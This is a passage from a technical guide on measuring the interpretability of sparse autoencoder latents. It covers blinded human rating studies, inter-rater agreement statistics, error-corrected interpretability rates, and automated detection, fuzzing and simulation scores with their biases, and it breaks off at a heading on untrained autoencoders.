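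The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. This is a small difference on a scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to a net lead of 13 single steps, such as from maybe to yes, in every 100 pairs. The p-value was 0.060, so if Gated latents were no more interpretable than standard ones, a result this favourable would occur at most about 6% of the time. The test was one-sided, so it could only detect an advantage for the Gated design. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of roughly 0.12. Neither model showed a clear difference on its own (p = 0.15 for Pythia and 0.13 for Gemma).

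Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated latents are at least comparable to standard ones, but could not say definitively that Gated latents are better. This is a fair reading, since the interval makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely, and such a loss was probably the main worry about a new design.

Almost all of the advantage came from the MLP outputs, where the difference was 0.40 (p = 0.003). The difference was 0.05 for attention outputs and −0.07 for the residual stream. The MLP result would remain significant after correcting for testing three sites, but it came from a follow-up analysis, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test again.

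The blinding had one known lapse. Because of a debugging problem, raters judged the latents from Gemma's attention layers (64 of the 192 Gemma latents) separately, so they knew which site these came from. This didn't tell them which latents were Gated, so it is unlikely to have biased the main comparison much. It matters more for comparisons between sites, since raters may have had different expectations of attention latents. Raters might also have been able to guess which latents came from standard dictionaries. The researchers mention that these dictionaries tend to produce many weak activations, because they lack the threshold that Gated ones have, and expert raters who saw an activation histogram could have noticed this.

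Each latent had only one rater, so the study can't show how often two people would agree about the same latent. The researchers found weak signs that raters judged differently, with p-values of 0.03 for Gemma and 0.13 for Pythia. They took this as a reminder that such labels remain partly subjective.

### Later blind comparisons

Several of the same researchers used nearly the same design in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, where each latent has its own learned threshold. TopK autoencoders, a third kind, keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. The study used 81 dictionaries, covering all three kinds at three levels of sparsity, trained on three layers and three sites of Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one latent from every dictionary, in random order and with passages from the whole activation range. They gave 405 ratings in total, or 135 for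 each kind.

The three kinds received similar ratings. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of JumpReLU dictionaries, cites this result as evidence about its own latents. The result supports choosing between the three designs on other grounds, but it can't settle what share of any one dictionary is interpretable, because each dictionary contributed only five latents. The rating study had a suitable control, a JumpReLU autoencoder with random weights, but used it only in the automated test, where it scored much worse than the trained autoencoders but still clearly above zero. The human raters weren't shown its latents, so we don't know how lenient they were.

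The transcoder study compared a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Pythia-410M. A transcoder has the same parts as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the input. The authors drew 50 random latents from each dictionary, shuffled them and rated all 100 before looking up which dictionary each came from.

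| | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Maybe | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Fires on a single token regardless of context (among the interpretable) | 6 | 16 |

The difference between 41 and 38 could easily be chance. The bottom row concerns latents that fire on one word wherever it appears, which are easy to interpret but give little information beyond the word itself. Without them, the counts are 35 and 22. So two dictionaries with almost the same interpretability rate can differ in how much a reader can learn about the model from their interpretable latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) later found higher automated scores for transcoders, which matches the direction of the 2024 counts. One weakness of the 2024 rating is that it relied on the strongest activations. Its raters were also authors, though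 the shuffling kept them from knowingly favouring either dictionary.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested whether its authors judged interpretability differently from outsiders. The authors rated 640 randomly chosen items per layer of an image model, a mixture of latents and neurons, without knowing which were which. Sixteen people from outside the field then did a similar task. Both groups found the latents significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer, so the authors' hopes alone don't explain that difference. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where latents often stood for things that take effort to recognise, such as the gap between two objects.

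In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a protein model, which takes sequences of amino acids as input. According to a summary on the website Deep Paper, experts in a blinded comparison rated roughly 80% of the latents as interpretable, but very few of the neurons.

Blinding raters doesn't correct for bias in how the items were selected. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, collected blinded labels from online raters for ten neurons in an image model, all selected because they responded strongly to one concept. The labels are good evidence about those ten neurons, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the layer's 2,560 neurons is interpretable.

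Raters' confidence is also a poor guide. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe image latents and say how sure they were. Participants were most confident about latents from DINOv2, which ranked last of six models when people had to predict where in an image a latent would fire. A tester who uses the 2023 rubric should therefore report its confidence points separately.

### Agreement beyond chance

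Two raters who say yes to most latents will agree often even if they are guessing. Suppose that they each rate the same 200 latents and each says yes to 160:

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| First rater: no | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 150 of the 200, or 75%, which sounds respectable. But if each had said yes at random 80% of the time, they would both say yes to 64% of latents and both say no to 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the agreement expected by chance $p_e$, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

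$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.22$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The raters agreed only weakly on which latents to reject. The second rater rejected 15 of the 40 latents that the first rejected, compared with the 8 expected by chance.

Both raters would report an interpretability rate of 80%, but the rate is 67.5% if a latent has to satisfy both of them and 92.5% if one is enough. A reader who saw only the two 80% figures would think the raters agreed perfectly.

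Kappa also depends on how many latents fall into each category, so comparing it between studies is risky. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two people judged whether written descriptions of what 40 latents do were plausible. They agreed on pass or fail for 37 of them, with a kappa of 0.826. They also sorted the latents by a further set of labels and agreed on only 70%, less than the 75% in the example above. Kappa was still 0.576, because the labels were spread over several categories and chance agreement was only about 29%. Both kappas are imprecise with so few latents, and a rough 95% interval for the first runs from about 0.64 to nearly 1.

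The choice of items can raise kappa too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.83 between a language model's classifications of latents and a rule based on three numerical criteria. For each set of layers it tested, it used 1,000 latents per layer that met all three criteria and 1,000 that met none, leaving out the latents in between, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The even split also raises kappa. A judge that is right 91.5% of the time on both groups has a kappa of 0.83 when the groups are equal in size, but about 0.64 when one group contains 90% of the latents.

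With yes, maybe and no, a disagreement between yes and maybe is less serious than one between yes and no. A weighted kappa allows for this by giving each kind of disagreement a penalty $w_{ab}$:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, p_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, e_{ab}}, \qquad w_{ab} = (a-b)^2$$

Here $p_{ab}$ is the share of latents to which the first rater gives score $a$ and the second gives $b$, and $e_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, a disagreement between yes and no counts four times as much as one between yes and maybe. The tester should choose the weights before seeing the ratings, because the choice of weights can change the result noticeably.

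High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right. The two annotators in the 2021 BERT study usually agreed that there was a pattern even in sentences selected using random directions. Kappa can expose careless or idiosyncratic rating, but control items are still needed to expose mistakes that raters share.

Measuring agreement requires two independent ratings for at least part of the sample, recorded before the raters talk to each other. Publishing the full table of counts is better than publishing kappa alone, because readers can use the table to calculate kappa and the share of latents judged interpretable by each rater, by both, and by at least one.

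### Correcting the rate for rater error

If the tester knows how often raters make mistakes, they can adjust the interpretability rate. Let $s$ be the sensitivity, the share of truly interpretable latents to which raters say yes, and let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of uninterpretable ones to which they also say yes. If the true rate is $R$, the share of yeses that the tester should expect is

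$$q = sR + f(1 - R)$$

and solving for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If raters say yes to 78% of the sample, to 25% of uninterpretable items and to 95% of interpretable ones, the corrected rate is

$$R = \frac{0.78 - 0.25}{0.95 - 0.25} \approx 0.76$$

The adjustment is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 latents, about 757 would be interpretable, and raters would miss 38 of them and wrongly accept 61 of the other 243. The errors no longer balance when the observed rate is lower, so an observed 50% would be adjusted to 36%, and an observed 25% to zero.

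Dividing by $s - f$ also stretches the margin of error. With a sample of 100 latents, the uncorrected 78% has a 95% interval of about 70% to 86%. If the tester knew the error rates exactly, the corrected interval would be 64% to 87%. In practice the tester has to estimate them from control items, which adds more uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-R)^2 f(1-f)}{n_f} + \frac{R^2 s(1-s)}{n_s}\right]$$

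where $n$ is the number of sampled latents, $n_f$ the number of uninterpretable controls and $n_s$ the number of interpretable ones. With 40 controls of each kind, the interval widens to about 61% to 90%. If raters say yes to controls almost as often as to clear latents, $s - f$ is close to zero and the interval covers nearly everything. No formula can rescue a rating in which people can't tell the two apart.

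Sensitivity is hard to measure because the tester needs latents known to be interpretable without relying on a rater's opinion. One source is latents that a simple rule can check, such as those that fire on a particular script. These tend to be unusually easy to interpret, so they probably lead the tester to overestimate sensitivity. If the true sensitivity in the example were 85% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would rise from 76% to 88%. A tester who reports a corrected rate should therefore also give the uncorrected rate and show how the result changes under other plausible error rates.

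### When a yes on a control item is correct

The formula assumes that every yes to a control item is a mistake, but some control items have a real pattern. A few neurons respond to a single thing, and a rater who says so is right. A model with random weights still gives each word its own input vector, and the random layers don't necessarily erase the differences between these vectors. A latent trained on such a model can therefore fire reliably on one word. "Fires on the word 'because'" may then be an accurate description, even though the model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores have trouble separating trained models from random ones, and this may be part of the reason.

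Random directions are less clear-cut as controls. The sentences in the BERT study often did share a property, so answering yes was wrong only if it meant that the direction represented that property everywhere. Whether a yes is an error therefore depends on the rubric's question and on how much of the activation range the dashboard shows.

When a control has a genuine pattern, a rater who says yes to it is correct, and counting that answer as a false positive makes the corrected rate of interpretable latents too low. If raters say yes to 25% of the controls, but 15 of those 25 percentage points come from controls with a genuine pattern, the false-positive rate is closer to 10%, and the corrected rate rises from 76% to 80%.

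Scrambled dashboards are the best source for $f$, because the tester knows that no single latent produced the passages. Some will share a theme by accident, but rereading the rater's written explanation usually settles whether it fits. Scrambled dashboards are also too easy to reject, because raters are more likely to accept a real but muddled latent, with half its passages on one subject, than a page of unrelated extracts. The true $f$ for the dictionary's own unclear latents may therefore be higher. Neurons, random directions and latents from random-weight models work better as comparisons, with their yes-rates reported next to the dictionary's. If raters accept 78% of the dictionary's latents and 60% of the latents from a random-weight model, readers should see both numbers, because many of those 60% may be readable and subtracting would hide that.

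## Automated detection and fuzzing scores

A person rates a latent from about twenty passages, but a judge model can check a written explanation against a hundred for less than a cent, so testers add automated scores to the human ratings. These scores measure how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires. A low score may mean that the latent has no clear pattern, that the explanation missed the pattern, or that the judge misapplied a good explanation.

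### From activations to a scored explanation

The usual pipeline has four steps, shown here with the settings that Paulo and colleagues used:

1. Run the model over a corpus and record where each latent fires. They used ten million tokens of web text.
2. Choose active passages for each latent. They took 40, each 32 tokens long.
3. Give these to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common. The active tokens appear between double angle brackets, with their activation strengths listed after the passage.
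4. Give the description to a judge model, which uses it to make predictions about passages that the explainer did not see.

The choice of passages in step 2 can change the score a lot. For one latent, the passages with the strongest activations led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole activation range led to a broader explanation, which also covered words such as "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For another latent, the strongest activations led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

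A tester can therefore have the explainer write both versions and keep the better one. The final score should come from passages not used to choose between them, because the chosen version may have won partly by luck.

### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It then simulated each neuron, which means that it predicted from the explanation alone how strongly the neuron would fire on every token of a passage. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ the predicted one, the simulation score is their correlation:

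$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly.

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each latent on 100 passages:

| Method | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Llama 70B, per 100,000 latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 latents |
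|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The less compute-intensive form of simulation needs the probabilities that the judge assigns to its prompt tokens, which the providers of leading closed models did not reveal.

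Cost matters less to a tester with a sample of 100 latents, who could run even the slowest method with Claude for about $220. Bias is a more serious problem. Testers usually run simulation only on passages where the latent fires, so the score is a poor test of whether the explanation fits text where the latent doesn't fire. EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would still score well because the latent fires on "stop" in every active passage.

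*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the GPT-4 explanations, under which a neuron should fire on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

### Detection and fuzzing, step by step

EleutherAI proposed two simpler tests in July 2024, both of which ask the judge only for yes-or-no answers.

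For detection, the tester mixes active passages from every decile of the activation range with random passages that do not activate the latent. The judge reads the explanation, sees five passages at a time without highlights, and decides whether each one activates the latent. EleutherAI used 50 active and 20 inactive passages per latent, and Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each.

For fuzzing, the tester also highlights some tokens in each passage, and the judge answers whether every highlighted token fits the explanation. EleutherAI used 70 active passages. In 50 of them it highlighted the tokens on which the latent fired, and in the other 20 it highlighted about as many random tokens as are highlighted in a typical correct example. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), half the passages have correct highlights, a quarter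 are active passages with wrong highlights, and a quarter are inactive passages with random ones.

In both tests, let $s$ be the share of true cases that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and $f$ the share of false cases that it also accepts (its false-alarm rate). The score is the balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{s + (1 - f)}{2}$$

A judge that guesses, or gives the same answer every time, scores 0.5 on average. This isn't true of plain accuracy when the groups differ in size. On EleutherAI's 50 active and 20 inactive passages, a judge that always said yes would be right 71% of the time.

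Here is how a judge given the explanation "the word 'stop'" might handle five invented passages for the "stop" latent. Bold type marks the fuzzing highlight, which the judge does not see during detection.

| Passage | Latent active? | Detection answer | Highlight correct? | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please don't **stop** reading here | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The **rain** won't stop before Friday | Yes | Yes | No | No |
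| Add two **cups** of flour | No | No | No | No |
| Shares **rose** in early trading | No | No | No | No |
| We met at the bus **stop** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

In detection, the judge accepts both active passages and one of the three inactive ones, so the balanced accuracy is $(1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. In fuzzing, it accepts the one correct highlight and one of the four wrong ones, which gives $(1 + 3/4)/2 = 0.88$.

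In both tests, the bus stop passage reveals that the explanation is faulty, but a random sample would rarely include such a passage. Suppose a full detection test has 100 active passages, of which the judge accepts 98, and 100 random inactive ones, of which the judge wrongly accepts only the one that contains "stop". The score is then $(0.98 + 0.99)/2$, or about 0.99, although the explanation leaves out half of the pattern.

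### When the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores of 800 explanations for latents in Gemma 2 9B. The rank correlation was 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. It makes sense that fuzzing correlates better with simulation than detection does. Latents are inactive on most tokens, so a simulation score depends largely on finding the active ones. Fuzzing also tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, while detection tests only whether it identifies the right passages.

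One latent in this dictionary had a fuzzing score of 0.90 and a detection score of 0.43. Its explanation began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and added that the tone was often formal. The latent fired on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the judge could see that the highlighted verb was of the right kind, but detection has no highlights, so the judge had to decide which passages contained such a verb in the right setting. Almost any English passage contains a linking verb, and the explanation hardly narrows down the setting. The judge rejected some passages where the latent fired and accepted others where it did not.

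A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that the explanation identifies the right tokens but not the contexts in which they matter. The reverse pattern suggests that the explanation captures the subject of the passage but not the tokens that express it. Reporting only the average of the two scores would hide either problem, as with the verb latent, whose average of 0.67 looks respectable.

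Fuzzing can also be too easy. Another latent, which fires on parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge only had to tell highlighted links from other highlighted text in fuzzing, but for simulation it had to work out which parts of a link activate the latent, and the explanation did not include that information.

In EleutherAI's early results, the judge mostly failed to recognise wrong highlights in active passages, possibly because the task was too hard. A judge that accepts nearly every highlight can still score well on the correct ones, so a tester should publish $s$ and $f$ separately for fuzzing.

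Some latents score badly on all these tests because their effect on the model's output is easier to describe than the text that activates them. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6. Paulo and colleagues devised an intervention score for such cases, which measures whether text generated with the latent artificially active makes the explanation easier to guess. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on it than those with high scores. A tester who finds a low score should look at the tokens the latent promotes before calling it uninterpretable.

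### Why vague explanations pass

Most latents are active in only a tiny share of text, so the random passages in a detection test may have nothing in common with the passages that activate the latent. A judge can then reject a recipe or a stock-market report without knowing exactly when the "stop" latent fires.

The problem becomes clear when someone applies the explanation to ordinary text. If the latent is active in a share $\pi$ of all passages, the share of flagged passages that really activate it, known as precision, is

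$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a balanced accuracy of 95%. If the latent is active in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 passages include 100 active ones, of which the judge flags 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones. The latent is therefore active in only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, or about 2%.

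Even a perfect score on 100 inactive passages would not rule this out. By the same reasoning as for dead latents, seeing no false alarms in 100 passages only makes a rate above 3% unlikely, and at 3% the precision is still about 3%. For half the flagged passages to be right, the false-alarm rate has to be about one in 1,000. Showing that it is that low would take roughly 3,000 inactive passages without a false alarm. Testing a sample of 100 latents this way would cost about $18 at the Llama prices above.

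Paulo and Belrose (2025) encountered the base-rate problem in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents on one layer of the small open model Pythia-160M, then had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters predict each latent's activation from its explanation. Only 32 latents are active on any token, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the predictor would wrongly mark about 320 others as active. The observed rate was around 20%, which implies more than 6,000 false alarms per token.

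They could reduce the false alarms by rescaling each latent's predictions to match how often it was actually active, but the predictor then missed more of the true activations. When they fed the rescaled predictions for all the latents back into the model, it performed about as badly as if they had deleted the layer's output. A stronger judge might have done better, so the 20% figure does not apply to every explanation. But explanations with higher detection scores had higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms. Detection scores can therefore be useful for ranking explanations even when none is precise enough to replace the latents' real activations.

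*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) provides a way to see why balanced accuracy is so lenient. It checks how a metric responds when someone adds wrong labels to a correct explanation or removes right ones. Take a latent that is active in one passage in 1,000 and an explanation that fits it exactly, with a balanced accuracy of 1. Broadening the explanation until it fits twice as many passages adds false alarms on about 0.1% of inactive text. Narrowing it until it fits half as many cuts sensitivity to 50%. The resulting scores are

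$$\mathrm{BA}_{\text{broad}} = \frac{1 + 0.999}{2} = 0.9995, \qquad \mathrm{BA}_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{0.5 + 1}{2} = 0.75$$

The broad explanation loses only 0.0005 of the score despite being wrong about half the passages it covers, while the narrow one loses 0.25 even though it is right about every passage it covers. An explainer tuned to maximise this score would therefore learn to write broad explanations.

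How much this matters depends on how people use the explanations. Someone who looks up the explanation of an active latent mainly needs it to fit the text that activates the latent. But if they search explanations for "deception" and then rely on the latent they find to detect it, they need to know what else activates that latent and what deception it misses.

### Harder negatives

The remedy is to test the explanation on inactive passages that resemble the active ones. Large dictionaries often contain several latents for variants of the same idea, so other latents are a convenient source:

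1. Find the latents whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to that of the latent under test.
2. Collect passages on which these neighbours fire.
3. Discard any passage on which the tested latent fires too.
4. Run detection on the rest, and report the result separately from the result on random passages.

For the "stop" latent, the neighbours might supply 100 passages such as "please stop shouting" and "the train will stop at York". A judge given the explanation "the word 'stop'" would accept nearly all of them. If it accepts 98 of them, as it did for the active passages, balanced accuracy falls from about 0.99 to 0.50. An explanation that mentioned "don't" and "won't" would keep most of its score.

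EleutherAI tried using negative examples from neighbouring latents in 2024 but left the results in an appendix, because its method did not fully account for latents that fire together. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of explanations did not distinguish a latent from very similar ones. As a further safeguard, a tester can have two language models test each other's explanations.

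Scores on hard negatives can't go into the precision formula, because near-misses are much rarer in ordinary text than in the test. They can also mislead in comparisons between dictionaries, since a larger dictionary usually has closer neighbours and therefore harder negatives. A tester comparing two dictionaries could choose the negatives by a rule that doesn't depend on either of them, such as using passages that contain the latent's most common active token but don't activate the latent.

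### How precise one latent's score is

*SAEBench* runs detection with only 14 passages per latent, ten of them random. It scores 1,000 live latents from each dictionary on 128-token passages from two million tokens of text, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. This takes about nine minutes per dictionary.

The score is plain accuracy, so an explanation that matches nothing can still score 0.71. For a sparse latent, all ten random passages will normally be inactive, so a judge that answers "none" every time is right on 10 of the 14 passages.

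A score of 0.86, or 12 correct out of 14, is also ambiguous. If both errors are false alarms, the judge found all four active passages, and the balanced accuracy is 0.90. If both are misses, the judge found only two of the four, and the balanced accuracy is 0.75.

With so few passages, chance has a large effect on each latent's score. For a judge with accuracy $a$ on $n$ passages, the standard error is approximately

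$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.10 with 14 passages and 0.025 with 200, which gives rough 95% intervals of 0.66 to 1 and 0.80 to 0.90, respectively. The formula treats the answers as independent, so the real error may be larger when the judge sees several passages in one prompt. The formula also leaves out the variation from asking the explainer for a new explanation.

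Recent studies differ widely in how many passages they use per latent. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies latents that respond to whole 128-token passages, uses only eight.

| Study | Active passages | Inactive or random passages | Plain accuracy from always answering "inactive" | Standard error at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.13 |
| *SAEBench* | 4 | 10 | 71% | 0.10 |
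| *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.036 |
| *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* | Up to 64 | Up to 64 | 50% | 0.032 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.025 |

A test with only 14 passages per latent can be adequate for comparing dictionaries, because averaging over 1,000 latents shrinks the noise from having so few passages to about 0.003. The same test is a poor basis for deciding whether any particular latent is interpretable.

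### Average scores and pass marks

Developers usually publish an average score, but dictionaries with the same average can have very different interpretability rates. Suppose every latent in one dictionary has a true score of 0.80, while in another half have 0.95 and half have 0.65, so both dictionaries average 0.80. At a pass mark of 0.90, the rate is 0% for the first dictionary and 50% for the second. At 0.70, it is 100% for the first and still 50% for the second.

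The average *SAEBench* score is especially easy to misread because an explanation that matches nothing still scores about 0.7. If half the latents in a dictionary score a perfect 1 and the explanations of the other half match nothing, the average is 0.86.

As with intruder detection, the share of latents that pass depends heavily on the pass mark. In one experiment by Paulo and colleagues, about a quarter of the latents would pass with a minimum detection score of 0.85, half with 0.74 and three quarters with 0.63.

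Noise in individual scores also distorts the share of latents that pass, though it mostly cancels out of the average. In the dictionary where every latent has a true score of 0.80, none should pass a threshold of 0.85. With 14 passages per latent, a latent passes if the judge gets at least 12 right, and about 45% would pass by luck. With 200 passages, only about 4% would. Estimating the pass rate therefore takes far more passages per latent than estimating the average.

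*Beyond Token Scale* includes all 1,000 sampled latents in its average, even those whose explanations match none of the active passages. Dropping those latents would raise the score without making any latent easier to interpret.

### Newer explainers and checks

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to fix vague explanations by testing them as the explainer writes them. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the explainer starts with four hypotheses about a latent. It writes new text to test each one, runs the text through the model, and revises or rejects the hypothesis according to how strongly the latent fires. For one latent in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary explanation was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Test passages with "won't" and "don't" did not activate the latent at all, and the final explanation narrowed it to "can't".

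Han and colleagues compared their method with Neuronpedia's on ten random latents from each of four layers in each of three open models, with GPT-5 writing the explanations for both. They measured predictive accuracy, which is how well an explanation predicts activations on held-out text, and generative accuracy, which is how reliably new text written from the explanation activates the latent. Averaged over the 12 layers, their method scored 0.71 on predictive accuracy and 0.59 on generative accuracy, compared with 0.64 and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's.

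The second gain is partly due to the design, since the method revises its explanations using almost the same test. The baseline figures may be more useful to a tester. Explanations that predicted activations moderately well often failed to produce text that activated the latent, as one would expect if they were too broad. With only 120 latents in total, the study is too small to estimate how common this is in any one dictionary.

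*SAEExplainer* instead trains an explainer using feedback from activations. To measure how specific the explanations are, it reports a latent's average activation on high-activating samples and on low-activating samples, and the gap between the two.

Researchers also give the judge different instructions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a filter that rejects latents with unrelated meanings and treats explanations such as "things" or "context words" as suspect. The prompt also says not to reward an explanation that describes only the topic of the sentence. The prompt in *Beyond Token Scale* is nearly the opposite, since it asks for a topic, style or intent and forbids searching for trigger tokens. Each prompt suits the latents in its study, but a judge given the first would reject many latents that the second was written to find. The full prompt therefore belongs in the protocol, along with the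 judge's name and version.

*DECODE* (2026) runs three explainers and three metrics on the same latents to help determine why a score is low. If one explanation fails and another succeeds, the latent has a pattern that the first explainer missed. If all three explanations fail on every metric, the latent may fire on unrelated text, which *DECODE* classes as a fault of the autoencoder. Even then, a person should read the passages before the tester records a failure, because the explainers may all have missed the same pattern.

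*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how much *SAEBench* scores vary with the random seed, whether they track the known right answers on artificial data, and whether they can distinguish dictionaries at different stages of training. A tester can easily copy the first check by scoring the same sample twice, with new passages and new explanations, and publishing how many latents switch between passing and failing.

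## Testing automated scores against people and random baselines

A judge model can be wrong about which latents a person would understand, even if it scores them cheaply and consistently. The tester therefore compares its scores with human judgements of the same latents. The tester also scores a null baseline, a dictionary in which some part is deliberately randomized, to see how high the scores go without learned structure. The tester can then use human ratings of a few hundred latents to correct the judge's scores for the whole dictionary.

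### How closely judge models agree with people

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a training method that discourages latents from duplicating one another, and they use GPT-5-mini to score the results. To check its scores, they had three people repeat the task on 30 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, the annotators read 15 passages with the active tokens highlighted, wrote an explanation of at most 30 words, and picked out which of 15 new passages they expected to activate the latent. On average, 97.3% of each person's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, but the correlation between human and machine scores was only 0.74.

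The two figures are compatible. A mismatch of 2.7% is about 12 predictions out of 450, and each prediction moves a latent's score by one fifteenth, or 0.067. Dictionaries of the kinds tested averaged about 0.92 in the study's main comparison, or roughly one mistake per latent. When most latents differ by only a mistake or two, a dozen mismatches can change their order. The check is therefore better evidence for a dictionary's average score than for which of its latents pass.

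A sample of 30 latents is also enough to detect a judge that fails badly, but too small to rule out an error large enough to matter in an interpretability rate. With 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.87, and the three annotators' own correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. Even if a judge and a person gave the same pass or fail verdict on all 30, they could still disagree on up to about 10% of the dictionary, by the same $3/n$ rule that applies to dead latents.

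The design's one real strength is that the annotators wrote their own explanations, so they could notice patterns that the machine missed. But they read the same activating passages as the machine, so both would miss anything those passages left out. The annotators also had high-school-level English, and more fluent readers might have found more. Jin and colleagues then repeated the scoring with GPT-5, which changed each dictionary's average by less than 0.01, so the averages don't depend much on which of these two models is the judge. Related models may still share the same mistakes.

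In *From Input to Output*, the two researchers whose kappa with each other was 0.826 had an easier task. The system they checked writes an explanation of how the text that activates a latent relates to the words the latent promotes, and a judge model scores that explanation from 1 to 5. The researchers rated the same explanations for 40 latents without seeing the judge's scores. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with those scores, and they agreed with the judge on pass or fail for 38 and 37 of the 40 latents.

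Agreement is this high partly because the study chose latents to cover low, middle and high scores, and clear successes and failures are easy to agree on. When a second judge model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rescored explanations from the study's main experiment on 250 latents, it agreed with the first judge on only 80.4% of pass decisions. It would be odd if people agreed with the judge more often than another capable model did, so the 95% and 92.5% probably don't carry over to an ordinary random sample.

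The researchers could also see the system's explanation, so they may not have looked for a better one. Their ratings support using the judge to assess this kind of written explanation. The ratings don't show how many latents a person would understand from the dashboard alone, nor do they test detection or fuzzing scores.

Paulo and colleagues tested those scores against human ratings. People read an explanation next to a passage and chose one of four options, from unrelated to a full description of the active tokens. They rated 81 explanations across 700 passages, with at least five passages per explanation. The average human rating had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Two other automated methods, one based on text embeddings and one on how well the explanation helps a model predict the passage, had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34.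 With 81 explanations, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.43 to 0.72 for detection, so fuzzing's lead over detection may be due to chance.

An interpretability rate counts verdicts on whether a latent is interpretable at all, but none of these three studies asked people for that verdict before they saw any explanation. The human intruder study came closer, and in it the models mostly gave lower scores than people did. A tester therefore can't assume that an automated judge is too generous or too strict, and has to measure its error on the dictionary being tested.

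### An untrained autoencoder

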